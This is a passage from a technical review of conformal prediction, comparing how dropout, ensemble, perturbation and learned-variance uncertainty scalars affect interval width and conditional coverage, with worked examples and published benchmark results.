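Since q is the same for every input, u(x) must be proportional to Q(x). The converse also holds. If u(x) = Q(x)/c for some constant c, then 90% of the scores at every input are at most c. The 90% quantile of all the scores combined is therefore also c, and q is close to c when the calibration set is large.

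In *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) express the condition as the score having the same quantile at every input. This condition is an assumption about the data that the user can't verify at each input, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, derive a stronger condition that works for every miss rate at once. Suppose the data follow

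y = μ(x) + σ(x)ε

where ε always comes from the same distribution, which may be normal, lopsided or anything else. If f(x) = μ(x) and u(x) is any constant multiple of σ(x), the scores have the same distribution at every input.

If the shape of the noise changes between inputs, a single score u(x) may give the right interval widths at only one miss rate. For example, consider two equally common groups, one with normal errors of standard deviation 1 and the other with heavier-tailed Laplace errors scaled to have the same 90% quantile of absolute error, 1.64. A constant u(x) gives both groups the right width for 90% intervals. For 99% intervals, the Laplace group needs a half-width of 3.29 and the normal group only 2.58. Constant-width intervals with 99% coverage overall miss 1.7% of the Laplace cases and 0.3% of the normal ones.

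Bias can also break the proportionality. Dewolf and colleagues show that coverage stays equal across inputs if f(x) is off by a fixed multiple of σ(x), but not if it is off by a fixed amount. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in another, and every prediction is too high by 1, scaling by the true noise gives coverage of about 85% in the first group and 95% in the second, because the bias is larger relative to the first group's noise.

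### Two groups with different noise

The effect of a wrong pattern is easiest to see without bias. Suppose two groups are equally common, their errors are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the calibration set is very large. The table gives the 90% intervals for five choices of u(x), with the group with the smaller standard deviation listed first.

| u(x) in the two groups | Half-widths | Average half-width | Coverage |
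|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (proportional to the error) | 1.64 and 4.93 | 3.29 | 90% and 90% |
| 1 and 1 (constant width) | 3.85 and 3.85 | 3.85 | about 100% and 80% |
| 3 and 1 (reversed) | 11.5 and 3.85 | 7.7 | about 100% and 80% |
| 1 and 9 (variance instead of standard deviation) | 1.28 and 11.5 | 6.4 | 80% and about 100% |
| 1 and 2.07 (narrowest on average) | 2.04 and 4.22 | 3.13 | 96% and 84% |

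The constant-width interval covers practically every case in the quiet group, so coverage in the noisy group must be 80% for the average to be 90%. Reversing the scalar leaves coverage in both groups unchanged but triples the interval width in the quiet group, which doubles the average width. Comparing coverage alone would therefore not distinguish the reversed scalar from the constant one.

The last row has the lowest average width possible at 90% marginal coverage, but it covers less than 90% of the noisy group. An extra unit of width gains more coverage where the errors are concentrated, so minimising the average width narrows the intervals for noisy inputs. A user who picks the scalar with the narrowest intervals will therefore tend to choose one that varies too little. Angelopoulos and Bates also warn that the procedure with the smallest average set is not necessarily the best.

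### How an epistemic spread can reverse the order

A scalar that measures only epistemic uncertainty can rank two groups in the wrong order if the low-noise group has few training examples and the high-noise group has many.

Suppose a model estimates each group's mean from 10 quiet examples and 810 noisy ones. The standard errors of the two means are 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 and 3/√810 ≈ 0.11, exactly the reversed ratio of 3 to 1. The scalar correctly measures epistemic uncertainty, but errors on new cases are almost entirely noise. In the quiet group, uncertainty about the mean raises the typical error by only 5%, from 1 to 1.05. Adding the noise variance to the scalar, as methods that combine aleatoric and epistemic terms do, would restore the right order.

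The average width doubles only if new cases come equally from both groups. The coverage proof allows this mix because it doesn't require the training set to be exchangeable with the new cases. If new cases instead have the same mix as the training set, only 1.2% of them come from the quiet group. The reversed scalar then gives an average half-width of 5.04, against 4.92 for the constant-width interval, but its half-widths in the quiet group are still nearly 15, about nine times what is needed there. This failure is easy to miss in benchmarks that report only average width.

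### Calibrating each group separately

Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, divides the calibration set into groups and computes a separate q for each. Vovk proved that coverage then reaches the target in every group, because the rank argument applies within each group.

In the two-group example, calibrating constant-width intervals separately for each group gives half-widths of 1.64 and 4.93, the same as perfect scaling. The user can also form the groups by sorting cases on u(x). Then u(x) only has to separate low-noise inputs from high-noise ones, so the reversed scalar works as well as the correct one. This is a considerable advantage for an ensemble or dropout spread whose relation to the error is uncertain.

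The main drawback is that each group needs enough calibration cases of its own for stable coverage. Coverage can still vary within a group, because all its members share one q.

A more general approach uses weights instead of groups. It requires the difference between actual and target coverage, multiplied by a function h(x), to average to zero, which can partly avoid the impossibility result, according to *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026). If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this is ordinary group coverage. A smoother h can vary the weight gradually, for example with a patient's age.

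### Simulations with known noise

Dewolf and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated data. They drew the input features at random, fixed the mean and variance of the target as functions of the features, and then drew one true value per input. The data were of four types:

- The mean is constant and only the variance changes.
- The variance is a function of the mean.
- The variance depends on only some of the features.
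- The data come from a mixture of distributions.

For each type, they sorted the cases by estimated variance into three equal groups and measured coverage in each group against a 90% target. They compared constant-width intervals, intervals scaled by the standard deviation, and intervals that extend a raw interval by a constant at both ends.

In one experiment, the noise was normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to a tenth of the mean. The experiment used both the true variance σ² and a wrong estimate, 5(σ² − 0.5)² + 0.5, which imitates a fault seen in real models, that of overestimating the noise where it is low. The predictions f(x) were exact in both cases. The table gives average coverage over 20 test sets of 1,000 cases.

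| Variance used for the classes | Interval | Low variance | Medium variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | constant width | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| true | scaled by the true standard deviation | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| wrong estimate | constant width | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| wrong estimate | scaled by the wrong estimate | 88.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% |

With the true variance, the results match the theory. With the wrong estimate, the ranking appears to reverse. Constant-width intervals don't use the variance estimate, so they are built the same way as before and still cover too few of the truly noisy cases. They seem to have perfect conditional coverage only because the wrong estimate changes the classes. It puts the medium-noise cases in the "low" class and mixes quiet and noisy cases about equally in the other two, where coverage rates of 95% and 86% average out to about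 90%.

Other errors in the estimate had the expected effects. Multiplying the standard deviation by five didn't affect the scaled intervals, but it spoiled the conditional coverage of the intervals that add a constant. Large enough random errors in the standard deviation also spoiled the scaled intervals.

On the mixture data, scaling failed even with the supposedly true parameters. The formula lowers the true value by 1 when μ(x) is at most 2 and raises it by 1 otherwise. The result is still normally distributed for any given input, so scaling should work if f(x) includes the shift. Presumably the "true" predictions left out this shift, which would make the failure another example of bias rather than a problem specific to mixtures.

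Plassier and colleagues tested how coverage declines as the information about the errors gets worse. They simulated normal noise with a standard deviation of x², for x between 0 and 1, and corrected the scores with the true 90% quantile of the error, with random noise, or with a weighted mix of the two. They measured coverage on the tenth of inputs where it was lowest.

| Share of noise in the estimate | Coverage at the worst-served tenth |
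|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1/3 | 84% |
| 2/3 | 75% |
| 1 | 59% |

Marginal validity held in all four cases. The decline is gradual, so a rough scalar can still be useful, but one that varies at random gives some inputs poor intervals.

Conditional coverage can be hard to achieve when data are scarce, even if the noise is known. *Conformal Prediction for Network-Assisted Regression* (2023) simulates people or items linked in a network. Intervals based on the plain error did not achieve conditional coverage when the noise was uneven. A score based on the estimated distribution of the target was meant to correct this, but the simulations suggest that even approximate conditional coverage may be too ambitious when the network has very few links.

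Dewolf and colleagues also compared scaled and group-wise calibration on six real data sets of 372 to 9,568 cases. One of their models combined 50 dropout passes, each predicting a mean and a variance. Group-wise coverage stayed close to 90% in all three classes, while coverage with a single q was sometimes far above or below the target.

This result is weaker evidence for group-wise calibration than it seems, because the experiment judged the method on the same classes used to calibrate it, so the theorem already guaranteed success. The true variances are unknown, and coverage by true noise level might be quite different. In the smallest data set, each class had only about 50 calibration cases, which by itself gives the coverage a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

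### Checking coverage, and what the checks miss

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend two checks on labelled test data. Feature-stratified coverage groups the cases by a feature, such as age, and reports the lowest coverage in any group. Size-stratified coverage groups the cases by interval width instead, so the user doesn't have to choose a feature.

The first check can detect only coverage failures that vary with the chosen feature. In the two-group example, constant-width intervals cover 80% of the noisy group, but if noise is unrelated to age, coverage is 90% in every age group, so a check by age would miss the problem.

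Sorting by size cannot detect uneven coverage in constant-width intervals, because they all fall into one group, whose coverage is 90%. The check does expose the reversed scalar, whose wide intervals cover nearly everything and whose narrow ones cover 80%. But it can miss failures when a group of similar-width intervals mixes quiet and noisy inputs, as the misleading classes in the simulation did. A scaled interval's width is proportional to u(x), so sorting by size tests the scalar only against groups that the scalar itself defines.

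Worst-slab coverage automatically searches for groups of inputs with low coverage. A slab is the set of inputs between two parallel flat boundaries. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) draws 1,000 random directions and finds the slab with the lowest coverage among those containing at least 20% of the cases. It then measures that slab's coverage on a separate part of the test data, because a search through many slabs will find one with low coverage by chance. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes the version without separate data as biased.

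Chance also affects the simpler checks. If intervals have exactly 90% coverage in each of ten groups, with 50 test cases per group, the lowest observed coverage will typically be about 83%. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds that worst-slab coverage likewise exaggerates failures when test data are scarce. It proposes training a classifier to estimate, from the input, how likely an interval is to contain the true value. This method can find groups of any shape the classifier can learn, but detecting subtle or rare failures still requires many test cases.

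Dewolf and colleagues suggest plotting the distribution of the calibration scores separately for each group, which requires no test set. If the curves differ at the 90% level, a single q will give unequal coverage. When the plots are unclear, the user can resample the scores in two groups and check whether a confidence interval for the difference between their quantiles excludes zero. If the user changes u(x) in response, the final calibration needs fresh data.

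### Learning a correction to the score

A user can estimate the missing factor rather than assume that u(x) is proportional to the error quantile. Plassier and colleagues split the calibration set in two and train a model on the first part to predict the 90% quantile of the score from the input. They then adjust every score by this prediction, for example by dividing by it, and compute q from the adjusted scores in the second part. Marginal coverage holds regardless of how accurate the prediction is.

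Their theorem splits the error in coverage at a given input into the quantile model's error at that input, the model's average error, and the error from the limited size of the final calibration set. The last two are multiplied by a constant that depends on how much the score distribution differs between inputs. If that constant is 1 and there are 1,000 calibration cases, the bound on the calibration term is 0.8 percentage points, so the quantile model is likely to matter much more than the final calibration.

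In experiments on public data sets with several outputs per case, they reserved 2,048 cases for calibration. Without the correction, all three kinds of score they tested fell short of the target worst-slab coverage on most data sets. The correction improved this coverage for all three. It increased the average size of the prediction sets but reduced their median size. The two-group example showed the same conflict between average width and conditional coverage. A method by Gibbs and colleagues, which uses the weighted form of coverage, performed about as well but was 200 to 100,000 times slower.

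*ReCIRC* (2026) describes a more complete correction that replaces each score with its rank in the estimated distribution of scores at that input. If the estimate is right, the new scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every input, and the same correction works for all miss rates. But estimating a whole distribution at each input takes more data than estimating one quantile.

For a perturbation scalar u(x), the score is the error divided by u(x), so its 90% quantile at x is Q(x)/u(x). Dividing the score by that quantile cancels u(x) and leaves the error divided by Q(x). With a perfect correction, all five scalars and the reversed one would therefore give identical intervals. In practice the correction is imperfect, and a good scalar leaves it less to learn. The scalar could also be an extra input to the quantile model, which could then learn whether a large spread goes with large or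 small errors.

A learned correction is least reliable where calibration cases are rare. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) addresses this problem with EPICSCORE, which models the distribution of the score at each input and the epistemic uncertainty about that distribution. This makes the prediction sets larger where data are sparse. The extra width disappears as data accumulate, while the width that reflects noise remains. Intervals would still be wider than the noise requires in a low-noise region with few examples, but they would stay wide enough in the noisy region beside it.

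## Experiments on whether the scalars track a network's errors

Theory does not establish whether u(x) is larger where a particular network makes larger errors, so researchers test the uncalibrated scalars on labelled data. None of the studies reported here tests the generative spread, so the main evidence for it is the correlation mentioned earlier for diffusion samples. Most of the studies test classifiers, and their results may not carry over to regression. The main regression comparison, by Mi and colleagues, uses only images.

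### What the tests measure

The most direct test is the correlation between u(x) and the error. Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in a sorted list, so the scale of u(x) does not affect it.

Even a perfect scalar doesn't reach a correlation of 1, because individual errors scatter around their typical size. In the earlier two-group example, the errors are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 3. If u(x) equals the standard deviation, both the ordinary and the rank correlation with the absolute error are about 0.51. For any perfect scalar with normal errors, the ordinary correlation is

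r = 0.80c / √(c² + 0.36)

where c is the standard deviation of u(x) across inputs, divided by its mean. This gives 0.31 at c = 0.25 and 0.68 at c = 1, and it never exceeds 0.80. A correlation of 0.3 could therefore be nearly the best possible on one data set and poor on another, so it makes sense to compare scalars only on the same data.

A sparsification test drops the most uncertain cases step by step and tracks the average error of the rest. In the two-group example, the average error is 1.60. Dropping the half with the larger u(x) reduces it to 0.80, while dropping a random half leaves it at 1.60. Dropping the half with the largest actual errors would reduce it to 0.50. The area between the curve for u(x) and the curve for the actual errors is the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE. A lower AUSE is better, but because of noise, even a perfect scalar has an AUSE above zero.

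Detection tests measure how well u(x) separates two kinds of input, such as familiar and unfamiliar images, or correct and incorrect classifications. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar (or misclassified) input has a larger u(x) than a random familiar (or correctly classified) one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. A scalar can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still be useless for ranking familiar inputs by error, and most inputs are familiar when the calibration and new data are exchangeable.

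Squaring u(x) doesn't change its rank correlation, AUSE or AUROC, but in the two-group example it nearly doubled the average width of the conformal intervals. A good score on these three measures is therefore encouraging but doesn't guarantee narrow intervals.

### Why binning flatters a scalar

A common way to show how error relates to u(x) is to sort the cases by u(x), divide them into bins and plot the average error in each bin. This can make the relation look much stronger than it is across individual cases.

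Suppose the correlation between u(x) and the error is only 0.1, so the scalar accounts for 1% of the variance in the errors. Sorting 10,000 cases by u(x) into ten equal bins and averaging the errors in each bin removes nearly all the unrelated scatter but keeps the trend. If u(x) is roughly normally distributed and the average error rises linearly with it, the ten bin averages will have a correlation of about 0.95. With only 100 cases, or ten per bin, that figure would be about 0.30, even though the correlation across individual cases is still 0.1.

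Bins are still useful for checking calibration, because a scaled interval requires the typical error to be proportional to u(x), and bin averages estimate the typical error. The size of the difference between the averages matters. In this example, the average error in the top bin exceeds that in the bottom bin by only about a third of the errors' standard deviation.

Averaging over parts of an image can have a similar effect, even though the groups don't depend on u(x). When Mi and colleagues used eight flipped and rotated copies of each image, the correlation between variance and error was 0.39 for single pixels, 0.77 for patches and 0.93 for whole images. The whole-image figure is imprecise because it comes from Set14, a benchmark of only 14 images. An ensemble of eight networks had a whole-image correlation of 0.69 on the same benchmark, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.26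 to 0.90, which overlaps the interval for the transformed copies.

### Regression tests on images

The original experiments revealed little about how well the scalars rank errors. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide example, the dropout spread grew beyond the last measurement, but the example involved only one series. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried ensembles of 5 to 15 networks. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), they found that five networks did much better than one and that using more than ten added little.

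Ensembles then gained a reputation for outperforming dropout, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier studies in which they did. The spread of the members' predictions is still used to measure uncertainty. For example, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the members' probabilities as the uncertainty of an astronomy classifier.

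The results of Mi and colleagues don't support ranking ensembles first in general. They tested two super-resolution networks, which reconstruct a sharp image from a low-resolution one. SRresnet was trained on squared error alone, while SRGAN was also trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its images from real ones. Three of the methods perturb a trained network, using transformed copies, Gaussian noise or dropout that was not part of training. They compared these with dropout that was also used in training, ensembles of four and eight networks, and a network trained to predict its own variance.

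The table gives pixel-level results with the largest number of predictions they tried for each method.

| Source of u(x) | Predictions | SRGAN correlation | SRGAN AUSE | SRresnet correlation | SRresnet AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed copies | 8 | 0.394 | 0.121 | 0.269 | 0.153 |
| Dropout added after training | 32 | 0.376 | 0.141 | 0.303 | 0.155 |
| Noise added after training | 32 | 0.288 | 0.162 | 0.216 | 0.181 |
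| Dropout also used in training | 32 | 0.379 | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.144 |
| Ensemble | 8 | 0.326 | 0.144 | 0.206 | 0.185 |
| Trained variance | 1 | 0.393 | 0.137 | 0.393 | 0.133 |

On SRGAN, transformed copies did at least as well as every method that required training. On SRresnet, the trained variance was clearly best on both measures. Of the two networks in the table, only SRGAN supports Mi and colleagues' conclusion that perturbing a finished network gives uncertainty estimates comparable to or even better than those from methods that need training. The trained variance also needs just one prediction per image, although it has to learn from true values.

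Part of the ensemble's disadvantage comes from using fewer predictions. With 8 predictions each on SRGAN, trained dropout and the ensemble had nearly the same correlation (0.330 and 0.326), though on SRresnet dropout's was still higher (0.288 and 0.206). On SRGAN, going from 4 to 8 networks raised the ensemble's correlation from 0.290 to 0.326, and going from 8 to 32 passes raised dropout's from 0.330 to 0.379. These gains fit the earlier calculation of how much sampling error a small ensemble leaves in u(x).

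The comparison also favours the methods with more settings to try. Mi and colleagues tried noise and dropout at six strengths and four places in the super-resolution networks, and reported each method's best result. Transformed copies and ensembles had no comparable choice of settings, so the strong result for transformed copies is more convincing than the similar result for added dropout.

Added dropout worked best in the middle layers, where it barely increased the network's error. This agrees with the paper's theorem, whose bound is useful only if the perturbation leaves the average prediction close to the true value. Putting the actual error of the average prediction into that bound raised the correlation for noise on SRGAN from 0.29 to 0.58. A user can't do this for a new case, but the increase gives an idea of how much the variance alone leaves out.

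How the methods rank can depend on the evaluation metric. On SRGAN, with squared instead of absolute errors, trained dropout had a higher pixel correlation than transformed copies (0.351 against 0.296), but the copies still had the lower, and therefore better, AUSE (0.140 against 0.159).

A second task was to estimate depth from a single photograph of a room, using a published network. With eight predictions, added noise gave a pixel correlation of 0.288 and added dropout 0.284, while the network's own dropout gave only 0.134. Two predictions, one from a flipped copy of the photograph, gave 0.208. The published network had dropout only near its output, and Mi and colleagues expect that retraining it with dropout in the middle layers would bring its correlation close to that of added dropout. The gap between the two dropout results may therefore reflect where the dropout was placed more than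 whether the network was trained with it.

They also report the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a predicted normal distribution gives the true value a low probability. On SRGAN it was 9.3 for transformed copies and 1.3 for the trained variance, although the two had the same pixel correlation. The measure depends on the prediction's accuracy and the scale of u(x), as well as on how u(x) varies across inputs. Conformal calibration corrects the overall scale, so the poor likelihood isn't a strong argument against using transformed copies to scale an interval.

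### Confident mistakes in classification

Wang and colleagues compared transformed copies with dropout for segmentation, which outlines a structure in a medical scan by classifying every pixel. Their results therefore concern classification. They trained on 2,640 slices from fetal brain scans of 40 patients and tested on 1,180 slices from 16 others. For each slice, they made 20 predictions with random flips, rotations, changes of scale and noise, and 20 with a dropout rate of 0.5. They measured the uncertainty at each pixel as the entropy of the predicted classes in each set, which is zero when all 20 agree.

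Dropout marked mainly the border of the predicted brain as uncertain and often missed larger areas that the network had outlined wrongly. Transformed copies marked more of these areas. Among low-uncertainty pixels, the error rate rose steeply with uncertainty under dropout and more slowly with transformed copies, so confident mistakes were rarer with the copies. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the predicted structure's volume varied between predictions. This variation increased with segmentation error for both methods, but more strongly for transformed copies.

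These comparisons rely on plots, including a binned curve of error rate against uncertainty, so it's hard to tell how large the advantage is for individual pixels. Fewer confident mistakes may also partly reflect fewer mistakes overall, because combining the transformed predictions of U-Net, a standard network, raised the average overlap with the radiologists' outline from 91.9% to 92.9%, compared with 92.0% for dropout. A fetal brain can also lie at any angle, which suits a method based on rotations. But accuracy also improved on brain tumours, where 40 transformed predictions per scan raised the overlap of a 3D U-Net from 88.4% to 89.4%, compared with 88.5% for dropout.

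Alarab and Prakoonwit tested adversarial input changes on two fraud-detection tasks. The Bitcoin data contain 42,019 legitimate and 4,545 illicit transactions, and the test transactions came from later periods than the training ones. The Ethereum data contain 9,841 accounts, 22% of them fraudulent, and they split these accounts at random into training and test sets. For each case, they made 20 predictions with adversarial steps and compared them with 50 dropout passes and with DUQ and DUE, which each need only one pass. DUQ measures the distance to the centre of each class, and DUE adds a Gaussian process to the network.

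The adversarial method separated misclassified from correctly classified Bitcoin transactions with an AUROC of 0.80, while no other method exceeded 0.75. On the Ethereum data it reached 0.88, also the highest. Alarab and Prakoonwit chose the maximum step size for each task by its AUROC on validation data, which gave 0.1 for Bitcoin and 0.00081 for Ethereum. They accept that the method labels more correct predictions as uncertain, because in practice a person can review those cases.

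This comparison omits a simpler measure, which is how close the network's predicted probability, p, is to 0.5. A short calculation shows that, for small attacks, the adversarial uncertainty measure is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared steepness of the log-odds, the score from which the network computes p. The first factor is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, regardless of the attack. Some of the method's success may therefore come from information already in the network's output. A regression network that predicts only one number has no such factor, so the result is weak evidence that adversarial changes would track regression errors.

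### The network's own output as a rival

Other experiments compare perturbation with measures from a single unperturbed network, and perturbation often does worse. Mi and colleagues compared dropout with the entropy of a single classifier's output probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. At the pixel level, entropy had a correlation of 0.50 with the loss on street scenes, against 0.21 for dropout with eight passes. On microscope images of brain tissue, the correlations were 0.79 for entropy and 0.32 for dropout. Entropy also did better on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 0.67 against 0.54.

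Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, use the same kind of baseline. Their method, QUAM, changes the network's weights instead of its input, so it is not the adversarial scalar described earlier. For each new input it works as follows:

1. Start from the trained network and choose a class.
2. Adjust the weights to push the prediction for this input towards that class, with a growing penalty if the fit to the training data falls below a set tolerance.
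3. Repeat for the other classes.
4. Average how far the predictions of all the networks found along the way differ from the original prediction, giving more weight to networks that fit the training data better.

A network's prediction is uncertain if other weights fit the training data equally well but produce a different prediction. Ensembles and dropout may miss such weights because their sampling doesn't target weights that change the prediction for the new input.

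The table gives AUROC on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first test uses objects outside the network's classes, the second uses photographs from known classes that classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence, and the third uses the network's mistakes on ordinary validation images.

| Source of u(x) | Unknown objects | Hard photographs | Ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
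| Entropy of the single network | 0.626 | 0.792 | 0.867 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 0.680 | 0.827 | 0.796 |
| Ensemble of whole networks | 0.709 | 0.874 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble of last layers only | 0.562 | 0.686 | 0.657 |
| QUAM | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.904 |

Dropout and the ensemble of whole networks beat the single network's entropy on the unusual images but were clearly worse at finding ordinary mistakes. One likely reason is that their scores here include only epistemic uncertainty, while many ordinary mistakes come from ambiguous images. The ensemble whose networks shared everything except the last layer was worst in every test, which fits the earlier finding that copies with more shared training disagree less.

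The comparison with ensembles isn't entirely fair, because the whole-network ensemble combined pre-trained networks of different sizes and its score measured their disagreement with one chosen network. In another test, a small ensemble distinguished MNIST's handwritten digits from the characters in another dataset with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.888 for the single network's entropy, 0.876 for dropout and 0.937 for QUAM.

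QUAM requires a new search for every input, including every calibration case if the user wants conformal intervals. On ImageNet, Schweighofer and colleagues reduced the computation by changing only the last layer. QUAM still outperformed dropout on the unusual images when both used the same amount of computation. They also note that training one more ensemble member takes more computation than running QUAM on both sets of unusual images. Their theory allows for regression with normally distributed outputs, but all these experiments use classification.

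For regression, the closest equivalent to a classifier's entropy is a variance that the network is trained to predict. Its strong result on SRresnet suggests that it should be a standard baseline when researchers test perturbation scalars. A perturbation scalar is most useful when a network predicts only a mean and cannot be retrained, because the network then has no uncertainty estimate of its own.

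### Whether an ensemble is necessary

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) challenge ensembles more generally in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, arguing that a larger single network can match an ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Their experiments use image classifiers, including 137 existing models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 78 trained on ImageNet. They also built ensembles by training ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each.

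They begin their argument by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measure the uncertainty of any set of predicted probabilities as one minus the sum of their squares. The uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction then equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance between members. For example, if one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance between them is 0.08, so the average prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42.

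The variance was larger on unfamiliar images, as earlier studies had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member uncertainty, the expected variance differed by only a few percentage points or by a statistically insignificant amount. Members disagreed more about unfamiliar images because each member was less certain about them. This undermines the older explanation that disagreement gives an ensemble a signal of unfamiliarity that a single network lacks.

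For the Brier score, the squared error of predicted probabilities, the variance equals the ensemble's improvement over its members' average score, as in the 1994 identity for regression. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement with that from a larger network. An ensemble of four networks and one wider network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Their improvements over a single small network were correlated across images, at 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the new one.

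Some of that correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same small network's score. The correlation would be 0.5 even if the three scores were unrelated and had equal variance. To account for this, Abe and colleagues used controls and found that the improvements were about as similar as those from two equally accurate ensembles or two single networks. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

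The ImageNet results for QUAM don't answer this challenge. The ensemble detected unusual images better than a single network's entropy did, but it wasn't compared with a larger single network of equal accuracy, the comparison Abe and colleagues consider fair. The later proof by Dern and colleagues for random-feature models supports the challenge, because it links the ensemble's variance to the effect of widening the network.

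Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. They don't extend their conclusions beyond neural networks to other ensembles, such as random forests.

For regression intervals, the challenge is strongest on accuracy, because a larger network with smaller errors would narrow even a constant-width interval. But a network that predicts only one number provides no u(x), so it can't replace the ensemble's spread unless it also learns a variance or the user perturbs it. The finding about unfamiliar images doesn't transfer directly either, because it depends on the uncertainty in each classifier's own probabilities.

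### Matching the scalar to the prediction

More recent work suggests that the best scalar depends on which model makes the prediction. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) organises measures for classifiers by two choices. The prediction can come from one chosen network, the average of many, or a network drawn at random each time. The user can approximate the unknown true model by one network, by the average, or by all the plausible networks in turn. The three options for each choice give nine measures.

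On familiar data, they found it important to choose a measure that matches the predicting model. On unfamiliar data, they report that measures of epistemic uncertainty have limitations. Together with the results of Abe and colleagues, this weakens the older assumption that disagreement reliably indicates unfamiliar inputs.

Schweighofer and colleagues study only classification, but the same idea applies easily to regression. Suppose a user trains the five networks from the potency example, whose predictions had a spread of 0.2 around their mean of 7.0, but uses only the one that predicts 7.3. The root mean square distance of the five predictions from 7.3 is 0.36, so this version of u(x) also reflects how far the chosen network is from the others. If the user had chosen a network that predicts 7.0, the distance for this molecule would be 0.2, the same as the usual spread.

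## Benchmarks of the resulting conformal intervals

The most direct way to compare scalars is to calibrate several methods on the same data and compare the widths of their intervals. The comparison is fair only at equal coverage, because with normal errors a 95% interval is 19% wider than a 90% one. The two main alternatives to a perturbation scalar are the constant-width interval and conformalised quantile regression, which moves both ends of a predicted percentile range by the same amount.

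### Ten tabular data sets

Dewolf and colleagues compared eight kinds of model on ten public data sets with 135 to 52,397 cases. They split each data set at random 50 times, kept 20% for testing and aimed for 90% coverage. Their neural networks had one hidden layer of 64 units. Three of the models used perturbation:

- **Dropout:** the spread of 50 dropout passes.
- **Dropout with noise:** 50 passes through a network that also predicts the noise variance.
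- **Deep ensemble:** five networks that also predict the noise, trained with adversarial examples.

They tested each of these models without calibration, training on the full training set, and with calibration, training on half of the set and calibrating on the other half.

Without calibration, dropout intervals covered between 31% and 96% of the true values, and less than 70% on seven of the ten data sets. The two models that also predict noise covered between 86% and 100%. With calibration, the average coverage of every neural-network model was between 89% and 91% on every data set, so the widths of their intervals can be compared fairly. The table gives the average full width of the calibrated intervals, in standard deviations of the target.

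| Data set | Network, constant width | Dropout | Dropout with noise | Deep ensemble | Quantile regression | Random forest, constant width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| Ship propulsion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 1.51 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Power plant output | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.62 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
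| Building prices | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Crime rates | 2.02 | 1.81 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 2.01 |
| Facebook comments | 0.44 | 0.41 | far too wide | far too wide | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Blog comments | 0.58 | 0.44 | far too wide | far too wide | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| City traffic | 2.72 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 2.31 |
| Student achievement | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 3.10 | 3.02 |

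On the crime, ship, Facebook and blog data, the dropout intervals were 9% to 25% narrower than constant-width intervals from a similar network. On the other datasets, the difference was within about 5% in either direction.

Some of these differences come from the accuracy of the point predictions. The benchmark reports R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains, so the typical error is proportional to √(1 − R²). The dropout network's errors were about 6% larger on the concrete data, where its intervals were 5% wider, and about 12% smaller on the ship data, where its intervals were 10% narrower. Accuracy can explain both results. On the crime data the errors were only 3% smaller but the intervals were 11% narrower, and on the Facebook data the errors were the same size but the intervals were 9% narrower. These two results are better evidence that the dropout spread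 helped.

Quantile regression gave narrower intervals than dropout on eight of the ten data sets, though the difference was tiny for student achievement. Dropout with noise gave narrower intervals than quantile regression on six of the eight data sets where its widths were usable. This fits the earlier finding that a spread measuring only disagreement leaves out the noise.

Both models that predict noise produced intervals about a hundred times too wide on the Facebook and blog data. Comment counts are extremely skewed, and the training loss assumes normal errors, so a few huge values can inflate the predicted noise. The intervals narrowed sharply when Dewolf and colleagues discarded the largest values. However, they also suggest that a very wide interval may be sensible where a model has almost no information about the outliers.

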